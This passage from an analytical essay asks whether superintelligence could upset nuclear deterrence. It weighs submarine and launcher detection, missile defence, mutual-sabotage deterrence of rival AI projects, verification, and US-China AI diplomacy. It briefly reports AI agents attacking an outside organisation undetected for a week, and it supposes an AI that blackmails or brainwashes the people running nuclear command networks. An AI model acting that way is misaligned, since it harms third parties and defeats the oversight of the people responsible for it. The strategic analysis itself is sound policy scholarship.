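He thinks superintelligence would give its owner a similar advantage over a nuclear power. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers. Millions or billions of drones the size of mice would cross the border unseen and sabotage the weapons. If AI produced an industrial boom, robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. New kinds of weapon might matter even more. He thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI improved quickly enough, because superhuman hacking might shut down the other side's forces before the leading side had built much.

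The argument doesn't require any of these inventions to work perfectly, because they could be used together. Drones could destroy most of the weapons, hacking could delay the launch of the rest, and interceptors could shoot down any missiles that were still launched.

The Gulf War is a poor guide to fighting a nuclear power. A 99 per cent success rate is more than enough to win a tank battle, but a country that achieved it in a nuclear war could still lose several cities. Aschenbrenner also cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 per cent of about 300 drones and missiles. If all of them had been nuclear, about three would still have got through. And in 1991 the coalition did badly at the task most like hunting nuclear missiles, which was destroying the trucks that launched Iraq's Scud missiles. Iraq kept firing Scuds, and the US Air Force's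 own survey of the war could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two advantages that an AI-designed superweapon might give a state. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it subdue adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, perhaps by using new drones or devices that burn out electronics. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at its mercy. The state might achieve this by making the oceans transparent, so that submarines could not hide, or by building an effective missile defence.

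Katzke and Futerman expect a decisive military advantage only if AI improves too quickly for other states to keep up or interfere. They add that a superintelligence would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation, which is hard to dispute. But speed may matter less than they think, because a state that is behind might watch a slow, steady build-up for ten years and still be unable to match it.

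### Can the weapons be found?

Radar and most radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so navies mainly listen for submarines. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but the ocean is huge and noisy, and engineers keep making submarines quieter. Winter-Levy notes that submarines sometimes collide under water because they are so hard to detect.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from many kinds of sensor. A steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field, for example, and a moving submarine can leave a slight wake on the surface that radar satellites might detect. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) suggests adding satellites that search with pulses of light, which it says can detect submarines down to 200 metres. Underwater drones would then follow any submarines the satellites found.

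The light pulses would be very weak by the time they came back. Even the clearest ocean water removes roughly 2 per cent of blue-green light per metre, so a pulse that travels 200 metres down and 200 metres back keeps about 1/3,000 of its strength. In water that removes 5 per cent per metre, it keeps about a billionth. A superintelligence could design a better detector, but it couldn't make the water clearer. Submarines could also stay under cloud, which blocks the light.

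Still, submarines haven't always been safe. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet ones, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy says this tracking was never good enough for the US to disarm the Soviet Union. He cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

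Pruet and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how AI could make such a forecast wrong. If AI made undersea sensing progress ten times faster from 2030, the field would advance by a century in the following decade. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first went on patrol, sensing would already be 50 years beyond what planners expected at the end of that submarine's life. Faster research wouldn't help if sensing ran into physical limits, such as those on light, but the example shows that a 20-year forecast depends on an assumption about how fast science advances.

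Mobile launchers are easier to see. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and anyone training an AI to recognise the trucks can use pictures of them on parade in Beijing. The attacker also has to hit them before they move. A launcher driving across open country at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 700 square kilometres when a missile arrives half an hour later. Pimpale points out that a submarine could fire a missile on a low path that covers 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, which would cut that area to about 80 square kilometres. Doubling the launcher's speed would quadruple the area. Lalwani adds that the defender can hang netting over roads, use tunnels, build dummy launchers, or attack the satellites in a crisis.

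Missile silos don't move, and every major power knows where the others' are. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated that an American warhead fired from a submarine had a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and about an 80 per cent chance by 2017. They argued that hardening protected weapons less as accuracy improved, and that better sensors were making weapons harder to hide. They had warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, and they renewed the warning in 2023, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*.

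Lieber and Press were right about accuracy, which improved without modern AI. But accuracy alone doesn't disarm a large nuclear power. An attacker that aims two warheads at each of 100 silos might have a 96 per cent chance of destroying any given silo, but only about a 2 per cent chance of destroying them all. Four warheads per silo would raise the chance of destroying them all to 85 per cent, if the warheads succeed or fail independently. The silos' owner might also launch its missiles as soon as it detected the attack, leaving the silos empty when the warheads arrived.

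### Would more data solve the problem?

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks computers can't give an attacker the complete picture it needs. He co-wrote a 2018 RAND report that, according to Genetic Literacy Project, described "significant potential" for AI to undermine nuclear security. He is much more sceptical in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023).

*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, sets out Geist's two main reasons. First, some of the data will be wrong, perhaps because an enemy planted it, and an attacker needs a theory about which data to ignore but can't get one from the same doubtful data. Second, the attacker has to reconcile each new piece of data with all the others, and the computing this requires can grow faster than anyone can supply it.

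The point about computing is the weaker of the two. Lin notes that it applies to the worst cases, and that real battlefields may be easier. Nobody has shown that finding ten submarines is one of those worst cases. Lin also notes that a computer can often find a nearly optimal answer with far less work. That would help an ordinary commander more than one planning to disarm a nuclear power, for whom finding half as many submarines as the best possible search would be a disaster.

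Deception is a more serious obstacle, because AI can help the side that is hiding. It might generate false signals, coordinate decoys, or work out which movements an enemy would misread. Geist calls such systems "fog-of-war machines". Lin adds that the defender can test these tricks on its own forces, while the attacker has to guess which ones it will face. But Hendrycks and colleagues list a fog-of-war machine among the weapons that could erode mutual assured destruction, so the same technology might help an attacker hide its preparations.

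### Cutting the orders and stopping the missiles

An attacker that couldn't find all the weapons might try to prevent anyone from firing them. Lalwani says the American system for commanding nuclear forces has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and communications networks. Hacking such a system might delay a response long enough for other attacks to succeed. Winter-Levy considers this the most likely way for AI to affect deterrence, and the hardest to assess, because outsiders know so little about the networks.

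Even destroying the command system completely might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the same purpose. Most accounts describe it as passing launch authority to local commanders if the general staff didn't respond after an attack, though experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service (Horowitz, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*).

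In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon writes that if an AI could break into command networks, a state could disconnect them from everything else. He isn't sure what anyone could do if the AI could also brainwash or blackmail the people who run those networks, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the world's five biggest problems. An AI that only bribed or tricked a few officers could still do serious damage.

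Missile defence has to be nearly perfect as well. If 100 warheads survive and the defence has a 95 per cent chance of stopping each, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of stopping them all. Three independent attempts at each warhead would raise that to about 99 per cent, which is why Aschenbrenner's huge numbers of interceptors would matter. But the attempts wouldn't be independent if the same decoy fooled every interceptor. Missile defence also doesn't stop nuclear weapons delivered in other ways. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon points out that a state could smuggle small bombs into an enemy's cities along the routes that drug traffickers use.

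### Can an attacker build faster than a defender can adapt?

Pimpale expects AI to change the outcome by making military equipment cheap. If a nuclear missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defence loses any race to build more. It would win easily if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same. He thinks this could happen by the mid-2030s.

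Pimpale's own figures make it look difficult for AI to make interceptors cheaper than the missiles they target. He forecasts a tenfold fall in costs, which would only make the interceptor in his example as expensive as the missile. The example assumes a hundredfold fall. At two American rocket companies he examines, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, production and launches account for 31 to 51 per cent of spending, and research and administration for the rest. If AI made all the research and administration free, costs would fall by half to two-thirds. For a tenfold fall, production and launches would also have to become 68 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale gives some reason to think they could, because much of the price of a component is the cost of designing and testing it. But the country firing the missiles can respond with decoys, which are much cheaper than missiles.

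The outcome also depends on how far the defender is behind in AI. If it is only a few months behind, its costs will soon fall in the same way. If it is ten years behind and its industry is much smaller, it might not be able to build missiles and decoys as fast as the leader builds satellites and interceptors. Pimpale's argument is much more plausible in that case, while a shorter lead strengthens the sceptics' case.

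The defender would probably notice thousands of new satellites but might not notice better software. Winter-Levy warns that the United States could suddenly become much better at interpreting data it already collects, and other states might not know. Such a secret improvement could give an attacker a brief opportunity, even if the defender would eventually have found a way to counter it.

Armed forces are also slow to use new inventions. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well the armed forces absorb it. He compared the armed forces to someone at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". A superintelligence could write the new plans and manuals in an afternoon, but commanders would still have to trust them before using them.

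A defender can protect its silos most quickly by adopting launch on warning, firing its missiles when sensors report an attack and before any warhead lands. This leaves only minutes to decide whether the report is true. In 1983 a Soviet system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it had malfunctioned. Horowitz expects governments that doubt their second-strike capability to take more dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear systems, including ones that speed up escalation. A lead in AI could therefore make accidental nuclear war more likely even if it never came close to disarming anyone.

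### Who would take the chance?

Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike on the real target. A state can test its missiles and practise finding its own submarines, but any trial against an enemy's forces might look like the start of an attack. Fearon argues that simulations don't solve this, because they rest on assumptions that nobody can check against a real nuclear war.

Lalwani asks what a president would do if officials reported that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to trust a system that was far more capable than the people checking its work and that had probably helped write the plan and estimate its chances of success. Horowitz adds that people tend to overrate a new technology at first and may underrate it later, after it has improved. A leader might therefore gamble on the system early on, when it was least reliable.

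The odds of success also depend on how much damage a leader would accept. In the example of ten submarines, the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of destroying them all and a 91 per cent chance of destroying at least nine. Most academic experts regard the difference between destroying nine and destroying ten as meaningless, because the missiles from one submarine could devastate a country. American policy has long been based on the view that limiting the damage is worthwhile, and that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Missile defence makes that view more tempting, since it might stop some of the surviving submarine's warheads.

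An attack could be even more tempting if it killed fewer people in the target country. Pimpale draws on Lieber and Press to argue that accurate, low-yield weapons could reduce deaths there from millions to tens of thousands. That might weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons, but it wouldn't reduce deaths in the attacker's own cities if the strike went wrong.

A state that led in AI might never have to strike, because rivals who believed it could disarm them might give in to a threat. But the leading state would find it hard to control what its rivals believed, and a frightened rival might instead attack the AI project before it was finished. The leading state would also have to convince its rivals without revealing how it found their weapons, because they would move the weapons as soon as they knew.

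### Domination below the nuclear threshold

Nuclear weapons don't prevent every attack on their owners. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* points out that Ukraine has struck targets connected with Russia's nuclear forces, that Iran has fired missiles at Israel, and that India and Pakistan attacked deep inside each other's territory in May 2025. None of these conflicts became nuclear.

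A leader with subnuclear dominance could disable a rival's satellites, then take over its foreign markets, then stop its ships, with each step too small to justify a nuclear war. The economist Thomas Schelling described such "salami tactics" in the 1960s. The rival could respond by announcing a limit and taking steps that raised the risk of nuclear war for both sides, but it would have to decide which of the leader's steps was worth that risk.

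A nuclear power could still refuse some demands. Fearon doubts that AI would make it much safer to seize large amounts of territory from one, even for an attacker with swarms of excellent drones. Winter-Levy accepts that a superintelligence might find ways around nuclear weapons, but thinks that a state able to destroy an enemy's cities could still resist on its most important interests. So the rival could avoid being subjugated but still end up poor, isolated and unable to protect its friends.

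*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world. This is right if it means the whole world, but a country could still rule much of it without disarming anyone.

### Countries without nuclear weapons

Only nine of the United Nations' 193 members have nuclear weapons. The other 184 can't threaten to destroy an attacker's cities, so a leader could use force against most of them without having to find nuclear-armed submarines first. The Gulf War is a much better comparison for these countries. A technological lead of 20 or 30 years was enough there to destroy one of the world's largest armies in days, although governing a hostile population afterwards is a different problem.

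About 30 countries rely on American promises of nuclear protection. That protection would be useless if the United States were the country trying to dominate them. If China were trying to dominate them, an American president would have to risk a nuclear strike on Los Angeles to save Tokyo, and might be less willing to do so as China's military lead grew. Other nuclear powers could offer protection too, but they would also have to risk their own cities.

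Some countries might respond by building their own nuclear weapons. Japan and South Korea have the industry and expertise to do it, but a few bombs would not give them a secure second-strike capability. They would also need to hide the weapons and make them hard to destroy, probably while the leading AI power monitored them.

The countries without nuclear weapons produce about 45 per cent of the world's output. If a leading country with another 25 per cent controlled all of them, it would have about 70 per cent, well over the half it needs to outgrow the rest. The other nuclear powers could keep their weapons and their independence and still fall further behind every year.

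## Would rivals stop it in time?

A nuclear power that falls further behind every year has reason to act while it still can. Rivals could probably delay a government that was close to superintelligence, but they would have to recognise the danger early, and a delay would help only if they used it to catch up or reach a deal. By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, but neither had accepted a limit on what it could build.

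### Why a follower might act early

The political scientist James Fearon explained the follower's problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Wars are destructive, so two countries should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. But a country that is growing stronger can't credibly promise how it will behave later. It can offer to share power fairly in ten years, but by then nobody will be able to enforce the offer. Fearon called this a commitment problem, and showed that it could lead a declining country to attack even when both sides would have preferred a lasting compromise.

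In an invented example, two countries share benefits worth 100 in total, of which 10 come before the leader has superintelligence and 90 afterwards. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning everything, and each loses 10 in the war.

| What happens | Value to the follower |
|---|---|
| They share everything equally for ever | 50 |
| They fight now | 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 |
| The follower waits, and the leader later takes all it can | 10 at most |

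Both countries would rather share equally than fight. But once the leader has superintelligence, it can keep the whole 90. The follower therefore does better by fighting, because the most the leader can credibly offer it is all of the first 10.

Nuclear weapons change the result by making war far more destructive. If a nuclear war is worth −200 to the follower, it will accept domination rather than fight. But sabotage may be a better option than either. Suppose preserving the balance of power is worth 50 to the follower and sabotage has an even chance of achieving that. Failure is worth 0, and attempting sabotage subtracts 5 either way. The follower's expected payoff is then 0.5 × 50 − 5 = 20, twice the 10 it gets by waiting.

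The leader might try to commit to restraining itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AGI might let countries make binding commitments. But the follower would have to check the commitment before the leader became too strong to stop, using weaker AI than the leader's.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a country to race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence would mean, they might not know how far the project had got, or they might think they could still win. None of these should reassure people who favour a race. Such people usually believe that the rivals are racing too, so the rivals must already know what is at stake. A project with enormous data centres would be hard to hide. And if the rivals think they can win, the race is close,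 and nobody has time to spare for safety.

Rivals might also see the danger and still not attack, which has happened before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, and the Soviet Union and China both developed nuclear weapons.

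Theft might also make an attack unnecessary. Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Katzke and Futerman point out that if spies can copy the leader's AI, the leader loses its advantage, but if security keeps them out, rivals have more reason to use force. Tight security would probably also mean putting the project in one place, where a single attack could destroy it.

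In a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the countries that were behind regularly went to war. I would not put much weight on this, because players don't face the consequences of a real war. Governments' restraint in the 1940s and 1960s, when rivals were acquiring nuclear weapons, is better evidence, although a rival's superintelligence might alarm a government more than a rival's first few bombs did.

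### The threat of sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the deterrence regime that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, rests on three assumptions: that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival could control it, that spies can find out which projects are dangerous, and that wrecking a project is much easier than protecting one. If every government knows that the others think this way, none will try to build a superintelligence alone, because each will expect its rivals to wreck the project before it is finished.

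The paper describes a ladder of increasingly serious actions. Each has its own drawback for the attacker.

| Action | What the rival does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out what the project is doing | Doesn't slow the project |
| Covert sabotage | Uses insiders or hackers to spoil data, models or chips, so that the AI turns out worse than expected | The victim may blame its own engineers and try again |
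| Open cyberattack | Disrupts data centres or their power supply | The victim can repair the damage and retaliate |
| Physical attack | Destroys data centres or power plants | It is an act of war |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens or attacks things unrelated to AI | It could lead to nuclear war |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. Training a large model is unpredictable even when nobody interferes, which makes covert sabotage easy to disguise. The leader also has to withstand every rival. If three countries each had an independent 40 per cent chance of stopping a project, it would have only a 22 per cent chance of surviving.

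*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests several ways to keep threats of sabotage from turning into war. Governments should tell one another what they would do at each stage, build data centres far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial ones. They should also agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. The stalemate is meant to be temporary, giving governments time to develop better inspections and perhaps off-switches that several countries could use together.

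The paper's boldest claim is that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" between the AI superpowers, but there is little evidence for it. Espionage does happen. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. But there is no public evidence that any government has wrecked a rival's training run. It may have happened in secret, or perhaps no project has looked dangerous enough. Either way, leaders aren't behaving as if they expect to be stopped. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Trump told reporters in November that "Whoever wins SI wins," using his term for AI.

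The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weaker than MAIM's name suggests. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned it in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for an attack, which is usually easy to recognise, whereas MAIM threatens an attack on research that may look peaceful. Sabotage is safest when it looks like an accident, but it is then least useful as a deterrent, because the government whose training run failed learns nothing about its rival's resolve.

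### Would rivals know when to act?

One of Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's main objections in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) is that rivals can't easily see each other's progress. Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or designing a better AI. Rendall and colleagues add that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that even tests of its abilities are imprecise.

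Spies would help, but they would sometimes be wrong. Suppose 1 in 50 large AI projects is a real bid for superintelligence, and an intelligence agency detects 90 per cent of the real bids but also raises a false alarm about 5 per cent of the harmless projects. Only about 27 per cent of its alarms would then be right, so a government that acted on every alarm would attack nearly three harmless projects for each dangerous one.

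The project's owner may not know either. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, even with full access to its records.

Even with perfect information, governments would have to decide how much progress was too much. Deterrence needs a limit that both sides can recognise, and it has to come early enough for a response to work. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that MAIM would need changes to meet these conditions.

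In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to the critics that states should concentrate on deterring an intelligence explosion driven by automated AI research, and that deterrence can work without perfect certainty. This is reasonable, since a leader may avoid a risky project even if it doesn't know exactly when rivals would attack. But there is still no obvious point at which rivals should act. By Anthropic's measure, for example, the share of its AI research led by Claude reached 26 per cent in August 2026. A rival could have objected at 10 per cent or could wait for 50, and each further increase would look too small to fight over.

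### How long would an attack delay the leader?

Bombs can destroy chips, but the leader can store copies of its model elsewhere, and its researchers remember how they built it. Better software can also make up for lost hardware. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a leader that lost half its chips could recover its former position in about eight months without replacing any of them. If it lost 90 per cent, it would need about 27 months.

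If automated research made software improve ten times as fast, these delays would shrink to less than a month and less than three months. The real delays would be longer, because researchers need chips to test new ideas, but the leader would also be buying or building more chips. Rivals that waited for clear proof of an intelligence explosion might no longer be able to cause a useful delay.

Before that point, a delay of only eight months would let a follower six months behind overtake the leader, if the follower's own data centres survived. But the leader could retaliate against those data centres, and the two countries might then be about as far apart as before, both with fewer chips.

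Sabotage can also make a government more determined. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme, as the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer described in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). An attack on an AI project might similarly persuade the leader to move it underground and give it more money.

Hendrycks and colleagues think moving underground would be impractical. They estimate that a buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would be hard to cool and expand, rivals could sabotage it during construction, and insiders could still betray it. These objections are strong for a country in a hurry but weaker for one that expects several years of warning, especially as American companies already spend hundreds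 of billions of dollars a year on infrastructure.

Burying the computers could deter an attack even if it didn't make them invulnerable. In June 2025 the United States dropped 14 of its heaviest bunker-busting bombs on two Iranian nuclear sites, and its own agencies at first disagreed about how much damage they had done. A rival with less powerful bombs might not try to destroy buried computers.

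A leader could also spread the work across many ordinary data centres. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model in more than one. Dispersing a project makes it harder to destroy but gives spies and hackers more places to enter, so it protects less against covert sabotage than against missiles.

The balance between attack and defence may shift in the leader's favour as its AI improves, because the leader would get better at finding spies, repairing flaws and breaking into other countries' projects. It could sabotage every follower on the grounds that it was preventing a dangerous monopoly, and so gain a monopoly for itself. MAIM is most likely to restrain a leader while its rivals are still nearly equal to it, but that is also when they have the least reason to fear it.

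### Would anyone risk a war?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that either the United States or China would attack a nuclear-armed rival to stop an apparently harmless activity. They think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. This lowers the chance of a preventive war, but also the chance that anyone will stop the leading state.

A rival could attack to stop a state from developing superintelligence. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. An AI race might also make war more likely by adding to the existing dispute over Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC is based.

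In the earlier example, sabotage was worth 20 to the follower, waiting was worth at most 10, and a nuclear war was worth −200. With these numbers, sabotage stops being worthwhile once its chance of causing a nuclear war exceeds about 4.5 per cent. The risk might stay below that if the follower hid a flaw in a rival's training data, but probably not if it fired missiles at data centres in Virginia.

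Katzke and Futerman think a government might still convince itself that it could keep a physical attack limited, especially if it used conventional weapons. But the leaders of the country under attack would have to believe this too, and they would have only minutes to decide whether more missiles were coming.

### Is the race a trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer to hold back if it knew the other would too. They argue this is because the danger of war, loss of control and tyranny at home is so great. People often describe arms races instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does.

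Their example gives each country these values:

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

(The table in their paper produces a trust dilemma only if the second country's value comes first in each pair.)

If both countries hold back, or both race, neither gains by changing course alone. Each therefore has to estimate what the other will do. With these values, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that the other will too.

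Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification need not be close to perfect. That conclusion depends heavily on the 0 in the table, which makes holding back alone only slightly worse than a race. But they also assume that superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. If holding back alone means domination by an enemy, its value should be much lower. If it is −20, a country would need to be at least 72 per cent confident before holding back.

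Another of their examples shows how verification could change a country's decision. Suppose the United States thinks it would have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it built it, and a 20 per cent chance of China building it if the United States didn't. Suppose it also considers the two outcomes equally bad. The United States should then build it. But if inspections reduced the Chinese risk below 10 per cent, the United States should stop, even if it cared only about its own survival.

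Rendall and colleagues also argue against racing, but they warn of three slightly different dangers. They think the United States could lose the race, start a war, or lose control of the AI. They also doubt that a race to superintelligence had begun by October 2026, because China wasn't obviously trying to win one and neither country had imposed the secrecy of the early nuclear age. In their view, Americans who insist that a race is under way could provoke China into joining it.

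Their doubt is useful, but a government's public restraint is weak evidence about its secret plans. China's reported travel restrictions on AI staff resemble its rules for nuclear scientists. In November the US government also tightened controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government can take such steps for defensive reasons and still frighten its rivals.

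### What an agreement would need

Under an agreement to hold back, each country would need to be able to check that the other was complying. Katzke and Futerman propose combining satellite surveillance with whistleblowers, outside auditors and devices built into chips to report how people use the chips. Satellites are good at finding large construction projects and power supplies, and countries can use them without anyone's permission.

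Inspecting what happens inside a data centre is harder. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspectors must see enough to detect cheating but not enough to make the country they inspect less secure. A Chinese inspector who could read an American company's code could check what the company was training, but could also steal the code. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could do the inspection and report only whether the site was complying. Both governments would then have to trust that AI.

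Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control works best when the weapon is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and isn't widely used in the economy. Katzke and Futerman accept that this rules out controlling AI in general. But they think a superintelligence project would stand out, because it would need the largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product.

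This seems too optimistic. Companies train the most capable models to sell them, and a slightly better commercial model may also be a step towards superintelligence. GPT-6 Astra, for example, is a commercial product despite its "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. A limit strict enough to prevent superintelligence would probably stop companies from selling some valuable products.

The limit would also have to get stricter as software improved. At Epoch AI's estimated rate, a given level of performance would need about 1/180 as much computing power after five years. If governments banned training runs above a fixed amount of computing power, a small legal data centre might eventually do what had once required an illegal one. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to put superintelligence within reach of widely available hardware in the long run. An agreement might slow this by restricting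 research, but research is harder to monitor than data centres.

Aschenbrenner's main objection in *Situational Awareness* to an agreement to pause work on superintelligence is that a country could break out of it too easily. During the Cold War, a country that secretly built some extra missiles gained little, because its rival could still retaliate. A country that secretly resumed work on superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage within months, and each side would fear that the other was about to resume. He thought a stable deal was more likely if the United States first had a large lead and could offer terms.

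The danger from cheating depends on how early the agreement stops development. If a cheating country would need 12 months to get from the agreed limit to a decisive lead, inspectors would need four months to prove it was cheating, and other countries would need four more to respond, the agreement would work with four months to spare. But if automated research cut the 12 months to four, the country would gain its lead just as the inspectors reported the cheating. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was based on similar reasoning and aimed to keep Iran at least a year from having enough material for a bomb.

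Aschenbrenner's alternative has its own commitment problem. Rendall and colleagues point out that he assumes China would let the United States win, then either accept American terms or be defeated with bearable losses. If China expected those terms, it would have reason to act before the American lead became large.

Researchers also disagree about enforcement. Katzke and Futerman think the fear of restarting a dangerous race might be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike. Hendrycks and colleagues think treaties are ineffective without a threat of force. This suggests that sabotage and agreement might work better together. Each government would know from the rules what the others would not tolerate, and the threat of sabotage would give it a reason to comply.

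Countries could do some useful things without trusting one another much. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues similarly propose sharing methods of controlling AI, since no country benefits if a rival loses control of its AI. But better control would also make it somewhat easier for a government to use its AI to dominate others.

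### How far had governments got?

American and Chinese leaders first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023, in Woodside, California. Their officials met in Switzerland the next year, but the meeting went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and wanted to discuss export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally saw American proposals for limits as a trap.

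In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The incoming Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026. The following month, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to begin government talks on AI. TAG24 reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups.

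At their September meeting in Washington, the two leaders formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place by November, while China called it the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). China also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, whereas Trump rejects global regulation.

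In November Bessent described the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. Sharing them could help the countries' experts develop common tests, which any later agreement would need.

Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* said the channel would require each country to make its AI companies report serious incidents, and then to agree with the other on which ones to pass on. One gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The channel might keep a government from mistaking runaway agents for a deliberate attack. It could also give a saboteur an excuse, since a government that had damaged a rival's network could claim that its AI had malfunctioned.

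Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions on its own. The agreement didn't appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

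Even such a written agreement would do little to prevent one country from dominating the rest, because a government could have an officer approve every attack and still plan them all with superintelligence. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure might come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear rules reserved particular decisions for people. Both armed forces are trying to use more AI. Frudd notes that in September the Pentagon announced a new command for autonomous warfare.

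The two governments were still competing while they talked. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders were friendly in public but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Bessent saw no contradiction between competing and talking. He told CNBC that the United States had to stay ahead because its own labs were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

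### Calls to slow down

Some AI developers have asked for more than this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same. Trump replied that a smart president was the only safeguard AI needed.

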